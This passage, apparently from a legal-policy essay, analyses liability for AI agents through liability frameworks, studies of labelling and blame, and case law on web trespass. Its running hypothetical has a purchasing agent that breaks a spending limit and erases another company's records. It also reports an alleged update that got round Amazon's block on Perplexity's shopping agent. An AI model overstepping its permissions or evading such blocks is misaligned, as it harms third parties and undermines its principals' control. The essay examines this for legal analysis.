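*Operational Agency* proposes looking at the system's design as well. The goals that developers gave the system would be evidence of their intent, the risks it predicted evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards evidence of their care. If the purchasing agent's log contained a warning that its next action would erase other companies' data, the developer could hardly call the erasure unforeseeable. The same would be true of a carmaker whose own memos had discussed a dangerous fuel tank.

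The paper also treats the content of the training data as evidence of what the developer could foresee. This is less convincing, because a large model's training data describes almost every known danger, so on this view its developer could have foreseen almost all of them. The claimant would still have to prove causation and loss.

Some claims require proof of intent, not just carelessness. According to the UK taskforce, a company can be liable in deceit for a chatbot's false statement only if the developer or user intended the falsehood, or was reckless about the truth, and meant someone to believe it. Gervais and Nay argue that courts infer intent, attribute it and sometimes invent it to allocate blame or decide whether an act has legal effect, and that legal intent has never simply described what was in someone's mind. Treating an agent's lie as intentional would help victims, but it might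 make the company liable for deceit when nobody there meant to deceive anyone.

### Grading agents

*Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) would replace the choice between tool and person with a scale. Each system would be scored as minimal, moderate or deep on its computing, physical presence, social relationships and capacity to set goals and plan. Systems with few social ties, such as factory robots, would fall under stricter product liability. Makers and deployers of companion robots and AI tutors would owe duties of care to the people who come to depend on these systems. A future system that scored "deep" on everything would get a limited form of legal personhood. Regulators would reassess a system after a major update or a long period of use, and independent auditors would check the scores, because manufacturers have an incentive to understate them.

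The scale suits companion robots better than purchasing agents. The restocking agent has almost no social relationships, so it would stay in the lowest tier even if it had permission to delete every record in the shared system. Ning and Ding accept that systems that rarely deal with people may need different measures. A policy brief by interface, a European think tank, instead ties liability to how autonomously an agent acts. That would at least distinguish an agent that drafts orders from one that places them, though a complete scale would also have to measure permissions.

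### The restocking order

Under the Singapore method, a court would begin with everyone who had some control: the firm, the developer, the operator of the shared inventory system and perhaps the company that supplied the developer's model. The third company could probably show a closer relationship with the firm than Z could with Company Y, because it and the firm used the same inventory system. It would still have to prove what each defendant should have done, and a dispute over one permission to delete might require expert evidence about three companies.

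A strict liability rule could let the third company claim its $100,000 from the developer immediately and leave the developer to recover part of it from the firm. If liability extended only one step from the agent, the third company could claim, but a shop that missed a delivery because of the lost records could not.

The $40,000 order is mainly a contract question. The Singapore group suggested that a company whose staff review an agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel them within the week. That right would have solved the firm's problem if the supplier had agreed to it beforehand.

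Yao's method starts with the log. The order served the firm's goal of restocking, so it counts as collaborative planning even though it broke the $5,000 limit. Yao would then ask who allowed the agent to make large commitments without a cap or a confirmation step. The answer helps to divide the loss between the firm and the developer, but it doesn't settle whether the firm owes the supplier, because Yao's framework covers torts and not the validity of contracts.

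The deletion could fall into either category. If the log shows that the agent mistook the third company's records for duplicates and deleted them before reordering, the deletion was a means of restocking. If nothing in the log connects the deletion to restocking, it was drift, and Yao would free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. That could be bad for the third company, since product liability rules like the EU's exclude business data. The outcome might depend on a few lines of text, and if those lines are the agent's stated reasons, they may be as unreliable as the reasoning in Alice's case. A record of the commands the agent ran would be better evidence.

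Both methods require facts that a metaphor would have allowed the court to assume:

| Issue | What a metaphor assumes | What the Singapore method needs to know | What Yao's method needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the deletion | Employee: the firm. Product: the developer | Who controlled the power to delete, and who owed the third company a duty | Whether the log connects the deletion to restocking |
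| What counts as careful | Employee: what a careful clerk would do. Product: the safety people can expect | What precautions were reasonable for each party | Whether the agent had to ask before a high-risk step |
| Who pays if no company was careless | Employee: the firm, for the agent's error. Product: the developer, if there was a defect | Whether lawmakers have chosen strict liability, and for whom | Whether the deletion was drift, in which case the developer pays |

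### Metaphors that come back

Yao's categories still rely on familiar comparisons. When an agent chooses the steps towards a user's goal, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client is not normally liable for the contractor's methods. When the agent drifts, Yao compares it to an employee on a frolic, acting outside the scope of the job. These comparisons are looser than the precise structural matches Yao takes them to be. An AI agent cannot pay for its own mistakes as a contractor does, so Yao needs a further comparison to hold the developer liable, likening it to a company that gave a contractor dangerous tools. The frolic comparison also applies only if the user was liable for the agent to begin with, but under the contractor comparison the user normally is not.

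Some of these rules depend little on the comparisons used to explain them. A court could ask Yao's questions about the log, and hold developers responsible for missing confirmation steps, without mentioning contractors or frolics. The UK taskforce's conclusion about autonomous acts doesn't depend on the knife maker either, since that comparison only illustrates the rule on misuse. Gervais and Nay rely on comparisons much more, because they use agency law and employers' liability to attribute an agent's conduct to a company. Ning and Ding's scale runs from an advanced tool to something like a corporation, so regulators would mostly use it to decide when each metaphor applies.

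Even under the Singapore method, a court may need a comparison to decide how much care to require. An article in Solicitors Journal mentions one that likens a predictable AI tool to a domesticated animal and a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions to a more dangerous animal. A judge could use that comparison to set the level of care and still decide from the facts who had failed to meet it. Limiting a metaphor to one issue is safer than letting it determine liability, oversight and delegation together.

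### Precision and its cost

Assigning liability by control and foresight makes the loss more likely to fall on someone who could have prevented it. If the operator of the shared system carelessly let every account delete everything, the third company can claim against the operator directly. Under the employee framing, the third company would probably claim first against the firm, which might not have known that its agent could reach those records. Each company also has a reason to fix the part of the system it controls.

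Much of the burden of this precision falls on victims, who have to find out how several companies trained, built and configured an agent. The companies may treat that information as a trade secret. Some members of the Singapore group doubted that anyone could always establish what had gone wrong. A business that has lost $100,000 may reasonably decide not to spend most of that on experts. The uncertainty also hurts defendants, because liability that depends on facts discovered in court is hard to insure.

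Yao's method should be somewhat easier for courts to apply, since they can check whether a confirmation step existed without assessing the quality of a model's reasoning. But Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against actual judgments.

Legislators could keep most of the precision without burdening victims by requiring one company to compensate the victim first, as the Singapore group discussed. They could leave the detailed inquiry to the companies, which have the logs and usually more money. The first payer should normally be the developer if the agent runs on the developer's servers. If a business has downloaded and altered the agent, the first payer should probably be that business, with compulsory insurance if the agent can do more damage than the business could afford.

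## Experiments on what labels do to blame and checking

Liability rules can be written without metaphors, but the managers who check an agent's work and the jurors who divide the blame for its mistakes may still rely on them. If calling an agent an employee makes a manager check its work less carefully, the label can cause harm long before a court has to decide what the agent is. Experiments can isolate this effect because researchers can give everyone the same work and change only the description.

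Experiments on metaphors for crime have produced conflicting results. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city, which described crime as either a beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it. Readers of the beast version were more likely than readers of the virus version to favour policing and punishment over social reform. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor, and found no such effect. People became keener on enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they saw.

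*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Ziv Epstein and colleagues, 2020) found that describing an AI as an agent instead of a tool made it seem more human and changed how people divided credit and responsibility. Participants did not have to check the AI's work, so the study did not measure whether the label affects checking.

### AI agents on organisation charts

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues tested the employee label on people who review documents as part of their jobs (*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, 2026). They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance, mostly in the United States. 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts, and 31% said its leaders described AI as a teammate or employee. These are shares of respondents in two office functions, so they do not show how many companies do either.

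A company that puts an AI agent on its organization chart may still call AI a tool. Among managers whose companies had done so, 76% said their company described AI as a tool and 51% said it described AI as a teammate, so at least 27% must have reported both.

The researchers illustrate the practice with an invented agent called Heath Ledger, which works in a finance department and has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends which to pay, but a human manager must approve each payment before the agent can release it. Its software may be the same as that of an agent with no name or title, in which case any difference in how carefully the manager checks the invoices would come from the role.

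### The experiment with ALEX-3

In January 2026, about a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Each had 20 minutes to find the errors that the researchers had planted in five documents. The documents were the same whatever the manager read about their origin:

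- AI tool. The manager had used a generative AI tool to draft them.
- AI employee. "ALEX-3", an AI system that reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organisation chart, had drafted them.
- Human employee. "Alex", a recent hire who also reported to the manager and appeared on the chart, had drafted them.

The main measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall, the share of real errors that the manager flags. The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, eight of them correctly, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.40 and the F1 score is 0.50. A manager who flags everything gets high recall but low precision, so the score does not reward indiscriminate flagging.

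The researchers also asked each manager whether they wanted someone else to review the documents, and had them divide 100 points of accountability among several parties, including themselves, their team and the AI system. The table compares the AI-employee label with the AI-tool label.

| Outcome | All managers: tool label | All managers: effect of AI-employee label | AI on company chart: tool label | AI on company chart: effect of AI-employee label |
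|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Asked for extra review at a possible cost | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability placed on the manager | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability placed on the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Across all managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. For accuracy, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.04 to a gain of about 0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely.

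The larger effects appear only among managers whose companies already list AI on their charts. These managers were about 16% less accurate with the AI-employee label than with the tool label. HRD's trade-press article *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives the same figure for the version of the paper published in July 2026.

The word "employee" alone does not seem to cause this. Managers who thought a human had drafted the documents were, on average, almost exactly as accurate as those who thought they had used a tool. In companies with AI on the org chart, managers who thought the drafter was human checked slightly better, if anything.

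The AI-employee label also did little to make managers want to delegate more, though it made them more comfortable with the idea of supervising the software. In the tool group, about 43% recommended giving an assistant like the one they had worked with at least some authority to decide without human intervention. The AI-employee label raised this share by 6 points, which could easily be chance, while the human label raised it by 23.

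### Why the label might matter in some companies

Wiles and colleagues explain the result through accountability. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool regards the draft as their own work and expects to answer for its mistakes. When a subordinate drafts it, the manager can blame the subordinate for the mistakes. If the subordinate is software, the blame may fall on something that cannot be held accountable. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass gives the example of a company with an agent called Kevin, where people ask why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong.

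On this account, the label did not affect managers elsewhere because they did not take it seriously. A manager whose company has never put software on its org chart may find the story about ALEX-3 slightly silly.

Another explanation is that managers take the label as evidence that the agent is good. Wiles told HRD that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. If a company tests agents before putting them on the organisation chart, its managers have some reason to trust them more. Managers who check too little would then be overestimating the testing, and clearer accountability would only partly fix that.

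### How much weight the subgroup can bear

Most coverage did not distinguish the subgroup's result from the average. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors, "according to a study of more than 1,200 managers". O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, gives the same figure as if it applied to everyone in the experiment. The figure probably refers to recall, which fell by about 19% in the subgroup. A public summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who worked on the study, also omits the subgroup. Krass and HRD, however, make clear that the label changed little for most managers.

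The 18% figure comes from far fewer than 1,200 people. Only 713 managers submitted reviews that the researchers could score for accuracy. If 23% of them worked at companies with AI on the chart, the subgroup had about 164 people, or roughly 55 for each label.

The estimates are imprecise because the sample is so small. The label's effect on accuracy was 0.084 worse in companies with AI on the chart than in other companies, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. The interval for the accountability that managers placed on themselves includes zero. The result for extra review is much firmer, with an interval from about 8 to 42 points.

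The researchers compared the two kinds of company on 24 outcomes. Four of the differences were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. This is some evidence of a real pattern, but weaker than four unrelated results would provide, because two of the four measure accuracy and the other two concern requests for review.

It is also unclear whether the researchers planned this comparison. They registered the experiment in advance, but the public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the main outcomes without mentioning organisation charts or the division of accountability. The full analysis plan, which might cover them, is not public. If the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data, it would need stronger evidence, because looking at enough subgroups will usually turn up a striking result in one of them.

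Companies were also not randomly assigned to put AI on their charts. Those that had done so were larger, and the managers sampled from them were more junior. Wiles and colleagues found that neither daily AI use, company size nor working in the technology industry produced the same pattern, but they do not report a similar check for seniority. If junior managers are quicker to defer to a colleague the company has chosen for them, the chart may have had little effect on the result.

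The three descriptions also differed in more than the label. The tool was new and the manager had used it personally, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had done the drafting itself. Six months without apparent trouble is a reason to check anyone's work less closely, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had also been there for six months and managers did not check Alex's work any less carefully.

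About a quarter of the tool group later failed to identify correctly who or what had drafted the documents. People who did not absorb the label were unlikely to react to it, so the experiment may have missed a real effect.

The subgroup effect is therefore plausible but only moderately supported. A better test would recruit more managers, all from companies with AI on the org chart, and vary the label while keeping the agent's history the same. Until such a test is run, the null result for the whole sample deserves at least as much attention as the 18% figure.

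### Asking for a second opinion

Requests for extra review rose by 22 points. The data suggest that managers were not passing the work to someone else, contrary to Insights@Questrom, a Boston University site, which described the rise as an increase in "unnecessary escalation".

When requesting a second review carried no penalty, 98% of the control group requested one. The researchers therefore asked again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half, so managers did best by requesting a review only when they had done badly.

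In companies with AI on the org chart, managers in the tool group caught only 37% of the errors on average, so most of them probably should have asked for another review. The AI-employee label prompted more managers to ask. Managers in that group checked less accurately but were better at recognising when the documents needed another look, and the share whose decision matched their actual performance rose by about 17 points, from roughly half.

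The second review takes somebody's time, and a reviewer who also sees ALEX-3's name on the draft might be no more careful than the first. The researchers recommend giving each agent a human owner and setting minimum standards for review, so that people don't send work upwards instead of checking it. Matthew Kropp, a co-author, told Fortune (2026) that they are not asking companies to keep AI off their charts, only to be aware of how it changes people's behaviour.

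The poor performance under every label probably matters more for oversight. Even when managers thought they had used an AI tool, they missed almost 60% of the errors on average. They were working under time pressure, as are many people who approve an agent's output. A company that relies on human review would gain more from measuring how many errors its reviewers miss than from renaming the software.

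### Jurors who blame the AI

Unlike the managers, who divided accountability after a routine task, the mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues divided legal fault after an accident. Each juror judged two of four scenarios: a cloned voice used in a fake kidnapping, a diet plan that put someone in hospital, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The victim lost $100,000 in every scenario.

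The only change between this experiment's first and second rounds was whether participants could blame the AI. All participants read about a "generative AI system", so the results cannot show whether another label, such as "tool" or "employee", would produce more blame.

Given the option, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one scenario. They blamed it in about 40% of judgments on the manuscript and 37% on the deleted data, but only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet. The AI had clearly helped cause the loss in the first two scenarios. In the kidnapping, nobody could show that the scammer had used the AI's recording, and in the diet scenario, the AI's plan was safe and came with a warning.

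People did not need to think of AI as human-like to blame it. After assigning blame, participants rated the AI systems they used in daily life for mental abilities such as planning and self-control, and for the capacity to feel pain and pleasure. The two ratings had correlations with blame of only 0.12 and 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and neither was clearly different from zero. Two-thirds of participants gave AI the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure. These ratings covered AI systems in general, so they do not show whether a more human description of the particular system would have increased the blame.

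The participants' comments suggest they were thinking about conduct. One assigned the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data because it had not checked with anyone first. Another assigned the AI 35% for the same deletion, reasoning that it could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed.

Earlier experiments that Nguyen and colleagues cite also found that people readily blame machines. In one from 2021, participants blamed a robot, a group and a human about equally. People who blame a machine may still expect others to pay for the harm. When Lima and colleagues asked in 2023 who should pay for harm caused by machines, people named both developers and users, and expected developers to pay more.

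### Where the AI's share goes

When jurors could no longer blame the AI, part of its share often moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways:

- Absolute leakage assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share. By this measure, blame leaked in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI.
- Proportional leakage assumes that everyone else's share should grow by the same percentage. By this measure, the figure is 27%, leaving out two judgments that had put all the fault on the AI.

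The choice between the absolute and proportional measures is partly legal. The absolute measure treats the deployer like an employer, which takes on its employee's share of liability, as the union did in *Spencer v. Johnson*. The proportional measure follows how American courts commonly divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay. Someone who thinks deployers should not automatically answer for their agents would not count most of the 73% as leaked.

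Both percentages also leave out the judgments that never blamed the AI. Of all 389 judgments analysed, about 18% showed absolute leakage and 7% proportional leakage. Some of that leakage may have come from participants changing their minds. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still available. Participants could see their earlier answers, so forgetting does not explain the changes.

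### One juror's figures in dollars

Participant P033 judged the manuscript case, in which an editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system. The company behind the system trained it on the novel, and it later reproduced long passages for strangers. The author lost a $100,000 book deal.

P033 first assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor as user and 15% to the AI. When the AI could no longer bear fault, P033 assigned 25% to the author, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the editor. The author's share more than doubled and the deployer's fell, although the case was otherwise unchanged.

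Suppose that the author's own share reduces the award and that each defendant pays only its own share.

| What happens to the AI's 15% | Author's fault | Deployer pays | Editor pays | Author receives | Author receives if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer takes it all | 10% | $55,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8% | $47,059 | $41,176 | $88,235 | $47,059 |
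| P033's actual answer | 25% | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

P033's answer costs the author $15,000 compared with the first row and saves the deployer $25,000. If the editor cannot pay, the author loses $25,000.

The difference grows in a state where a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can also be made to pay the other defendant's share. Adding the AI's 15% to the deployer's share would bring it to 55%, and the deployer could then owe the author the full $90,000. Under P033's division, the deployer stays well below the threshold and owes $30,000. If the editor has no money, the author bears the whole $60,000 difference. P033 is an extreme example, since another participant who began with the same four percentages moved the whole 15% to the deployer.

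### Telling jurors what their numbers mean

In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed. This tested whether they would adjust their percentages to get the award they preferred. Only 10 of 258 judgments moved across a legal threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned rules without thresholds.

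Those who did cross a threshold rarely mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, where it could have to pay everyone's share, citing an assurance about data safety that was not in the scenario. Another reduced a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's claim, and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI each liable for the victim's whole recoverable loss, without much risk that jurors would invent fault to trigger the rule. This rule would help when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not in the 23 judgments where blame shifted only to the victim, because the victim's own share would still reduce the award. A rule adding the AI's share to the deployer's would deal with both problems if jurors first identified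 that share.

Real juries might behave differently. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, worked alone online and read one-paragraph summaries. Jurors hear lawyers argue about fault and then have to persuade each other. Neither this experiment nor the one with ALEX-3 tested judges or legislators, who have more influence over which legal category an agent falls into.

### The restocking order

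Suppose the five-person firm's purchasing agent must get a manager's approval before it orders anything. A firm that small probably has no organisation chart that includes software, and in companies without such a chart, the AI-employee label made no clear difference to accuracy. The firm can therefore give its agent a human name such as Alex.

In a larger company that lists AI on its chart, the subgroup figures suggest that the label would lower the share of errors a manager catches from 37% to about 30%. A $40,000 total on a $5,000 budget is easier to spot than a mistake buried in a job description, so a manager would probably catch it more often than either figure suggests. But a reviewer busy enough to miss the total under one label could also miss it under the other, and a spending cap would stop the order in both cases.

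The third company's $100,000 claim closely resembles the deleted-data scenario, in which two businesses shared a server and one owner's AI erased the other's files. When participants could not blame the AI, they assigned the victim an average of 41% of the fault, which would reduce a $100,000 award to about $59,000. That victim had set up the shared account himself, left the files unlabelled and ignored two emails recommending backups. In the restocking case somebody else operates the shared system, so the third company should recover more. Its lawyers would want to stress that difference to a jury.

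California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not specify how jurors should reassign the blame they would have given the agent, so they may place some of it on the company that lost its records.

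## Path dependence and the internet as a place

Experiments can show how a label affects a manager's checking or a juror's verdict, but not whether an early metaphor fixes legal rules for decades, because nobody can rerun the history of a technology with a different metaphor. The closest precedent for AI agents is probably the idea of the internet as a place. In the late 1990s American courts began to treat junk email and automated visits to websites as a kind of trespass, and lawyers are now making the same arguments about AI shopping agents.

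### Persistence is not enough

A legal rule is path dependent if it differs from what it would otherwise have been because an early choice became hard to reverse. A rule can last for centuries without being path dependent. Legal systems have long banned murder, but a legislature starting afresh would ban it too, so no early accident is needed to explain the ban. By contrast, driving on either side of the road works, but once a country has built its junctions and vehicles for one side, changing is expensive. A country can still reverse a path-dependent rule if it is willing to pay, as Sweden did when it switched from left to right in 1967 after years of preparation.

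Evidence of path dependence has to suggest that the law would be different now if the early choice had gone the other way, so a rule's age is poor evidence of it.

Oona Hathaway's 2001 article *Path Dependence in the Law* applies the idea to common-law systems, where judges follow earlier decisions. The first decisions on a subject can have more influence than their quality deserves, because later judges start from them. Hathaway distinguishes three mechanisms:

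- Increasing returns. Each use of a rule makes the next use cheaper. Lawyers learn it, businesses write contracts around it, and judges can cite it without arguing the point again. A better rule that arrives late may never catch up.
- Evolution. Judges mostly build new rules out of old ones, so the law changes slowly until a shock allows a burst of change.
- Sequencing. The order in which questions reach a court can change the answer, even if the judges' opinions stay the same.

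Sequencing is the least intuitive of these. Suppose three judges must choose a rule for unwanted use of someone's computer. Under the "harm" rule, the owner wins only if the use did damage. Under the "consent" rule, the owner wins whenever the use was unwanted. Under the "contract" rule, the owner can enforce only agreements.

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
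| A | Harm | Consent | Contract |
| B | Consent | Contract | Harm |
| C | Contract | Harm | Consent |

Harm beats consent by two votes to one, consent beats contract, and contract beats harm. If the first case is between harm and consent, harm wins and a later case replaces it with contract. If the first case is between consent and contract, consent wins and later loses to harm. If it is between contract and harm, contract wins and later loses to consent. As long as the judges refuse to reopen a rule they have rejected, the order of the cases determines which of the three becomes law.

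### The argument in four premises

The claim that early metaphors fix later law depends on four premises.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers reason through metaphors | A judge needs the comparison to reach the result | The judge reaches the result on other grounds, and the comparison only illustrates it |
| More than one metaphor was available | Lawyers or judges proposed others at the time | The technology had only one plausible description |
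| Precedent, statute or investment reinforced the early choice | Later judges follow it despite their doubts, or businesses build around it | Later judges abandon it at little cost |
| Another choice would have produced a different rule | Similar disputes came out differently under another metaphor | Courts using different metaphors arrived at the same rule |

A historian can usually check the second premise by reading the briefs. The fourth is much harder to check because it concerns events that never happened, and the best substitute is to compare courts or countries.

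### Junk email and an auction robot

American law treats trespass to land and trespass to goods differently. Walking across a neighbour's field without permission is trespass even if the grass is unharmed, but a person who touches a neighbour's car is generally liable only if this damages the car, deprives the owner of its use or causes some similar loss. A server is a chattel (movable goods), so its owner should have to prove harm. But a judge who thinks of a website as a place may be tempted to apply the rule for land, which requires only unwanted entry.

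In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), the online service CompuServe sued a company that sent bulk advertisements to its subscribers. Cyber Promotions had ignored requests to stop and disguised the origin of its messages to get past CompuServe's filters. A federal judge in Ohio granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, for trespass to chattels. Although the spam had not broken anything, the judge reasoned that it made CompuServe's equipment less valuable by using disk space and processing power needed for subscribers, and that it was also driving subscribers away. CompuServe still had to show harm, but not that its computers had stopped working properly.

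The defendant in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) ran something like an early shopping agent, which let people compare auctions on many sites. Its software queried eBay about 100,000 times a day, accounting for up to about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. In licensing talks, eBay wanted the software to search only when a user asked it to, while Bidder's Edge wanted to copy listings continually into its own database. When eBay blocked its addresses, Bidder's Edge sent its queries through other computers.

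A federal judge in California granted eBay a preliminary injunction against Bidder's Edge, although the company's queries had done little measurable harm. The judge reasoned that Bidder's Edge had no right to use even a small part of eBay's capacity, and that the load could become serious if other companies did the same. The judge also compared eBay to an auction house with limited seating, which could turn away people or robots with no intention of bidding. An auction house can do this without proving that they would cause damage, so the comparison brought the rule for goods closer to the rule for land.

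Not all judges followed that ruling. Less than three months later, another federal judge in California refused Ticketmaster a similar injunction against Tickets.com, whose software collected information from Ticketmaster's site. The judge found too little evidence that the software interfered with Ticketmaster's computers.

### Six emails to Intel

California's highest court considered the question in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails over nearly two years to as many as 35,000 Intel employees, criticising how the company treated its staff. He removed anyone who asked from his list. Intel complained that employees had wasted time reading the messages and technicians had wasted time trying to block them.

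The court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three. It held that an electronic message is not a trespass to chattels unless it damages the recipient's computer system or impairs its functioning. Distracting Intel's employees did not meet this test, because the company's computers had worked as they should. The majority treated *CompuServe* and *eBay* as cases in which the messages or queries had overloaded the computers or threatened to.

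Judges on both sides used physical comparisons. The majority likened Hamidi to a protester with a bullhorn outside Intel's headquarters, or to someone who complains by letter or telephone. Justice Mosk, dissenting, likened him to an intruder who takes over the mail cart in a private office and drops leaflets on 30,000 desks. Each comparison makes its author's conclusion look obvious, so the comparisons don't help much in deciding which conclusion is right.

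The majority also addressed the law professor Richard Epstein's proposal to treat servers as land. Under California law, an intangible intrusion on land, such as an electromagnetic signal, is a trespass only if it causes physical damage, so Intel would have lost even if the court had adopted his proposal.

### Whether the metaphor changed the results

Several scholars writing around the time of *Hamidi* thought the metaphor had shaped the law. Dan Hunter's 2003 article *Cyberspace as Place* draws on cognitive science to argue that people think of the internet as a place without deciding to. They talk of visiting sites and entering chat rooms, and judges who think this way find it natural to give website owners the rights of landowners. Hunter feared a "digital anticommons", in which so many owners could refuse access that nobody could make good use of the whole.

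In his reply, *Place and Cyberspace*, Mark Lemley agrees that the metaphor misled courts but is more hopeful that judges can resist it. He notes that nobody goes anywhere when a browser requests a page. He also points out that physical places have public streets, rights of way and other limits on an owner's power to exclude. Courts tended to forget these limits when they borrowed the comparison, which in his view is partly why the metaphor did damage.

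Glenn Cohen and Jonathan Blavin wrote in their 2002 article *Gore, Gibson, and Goldsmith* that lawyers first described the internet as an information superhighway, then as a separate world called cyberspace, and later as ordinary real space. Each metaphor makes different rules seem natural, because a highway suggests public infrastructure, a separate world suggests self-government, and real space suggests private property. Cohen and Blavin concluded that the choice of metaphor influenced the law.

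The courts may instead have been balancing commercial interests. On this account, CompuServe won because a spammer was shifting its advertising costs onto someone else, and eBay won because a rival was profiting from listings that eBay had paid to attract. The judges could have reached both results without treating a computer system as a place that someone can enter.

Both accounts fit those two cases, but neither fits *Hamidi* well. Intel should have won if judges were applying the place metaphor, because it had told an outsider to stay out, and also if they were balancing only commercial interests, because Hamidi had no business to protect. The commercial account could explain the result if free speech and open communication were added to the balance, but if interests can be added whenever a case doesn't fit, the account will explain almost any result. The old requirement of harm to the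 chattel explains *Hamidi* better than either account.

The trespass cases therefore give uneven support to the four premises. Many metaphors were available, such as the mail carts and bullhorns. Judges clearly used metaphors in their arguments, but it is much less clear that they needed them. The auction house in *eBay* is the metaphor most likely to have been needed, because the evidence of actual harm was so thin.

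Reinforcement was weak. *CompuServe* and *eBay* were trial-court rulings that other courts could ignore, and California's highest court narrowed the rule within six years without upsetting many established arrangements. The broader version survived elsewhere for a time. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court in New York upheld an injunction against automated searches of a company's database, partly because others might do the same. Statutes such as Section 230, the liability shield for online services, are harder to undo than rulings like these.

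Also, another metaphor would probably not have changed the result for spam. In December 2003 Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which bans the kind of disguised headers that Cyber Promotions had used, so the company would probably have lost eventually. Bidder's Edge might have done better if the judge had compared its software to a person noting prices in a shop window.

The order of the cases may have mattered more than the metaphor. Spammers make unsympathetic defendants, and a court that wants to stop one will not examine the evidence of harm too closely. If Hamidi's six emails had been the first major case, the strict rule on proving harm might have come first, and eBay would then have needed better evidence.

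### Gates in federal computer law

The place metaphor also entered the law through statutes. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access. It also lets victims with large enough losses sue. Judges can narrow a doctrine that judges created, as California's did in *Hamidi*, but they cannot remove the word "access" from an Act of Congress.

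The Supreme Court interpreted the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, using his own valid login. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded authorized access. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from off-limits files or databases, but not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court described the test as whether the gates are up or down. It left open whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password, or can be a term in a contract.

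In the spam and auction cases, treating a computer as a place had helped its owner. In *Van Buren* it helped the defendant, because someone who has been let through a gate is not an intruder. Justice Thomas, dissenting, preferred a comparison with goods, in which a valet may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride. Judges had switched metaphors, and the comparison with goods now supported the broader rule.

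The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the idea of gates in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop collecting information from public LinkedIn profiles. After *Van Buren*, the court reaffirmed an injunction protecting hiQ. Public web pages have no limits on access, as IAPP's *Amazon, Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* explains, so LinkedIn had no gate to lower.

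hiQ won that point and lost the dispute. The trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement through its scraping and use of fake profiles. The case ended in December 2022 with a judgment, agreed by both companies, for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. LinkedIn got from contract law much of what it could not get by treating its public site as a closed place.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

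The next dispute concerned password-protected accounts, which certainly had a gate. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant's traffic. When Amazon blocked Comet anyway, Perplexity allegedly released an update to get round the block.

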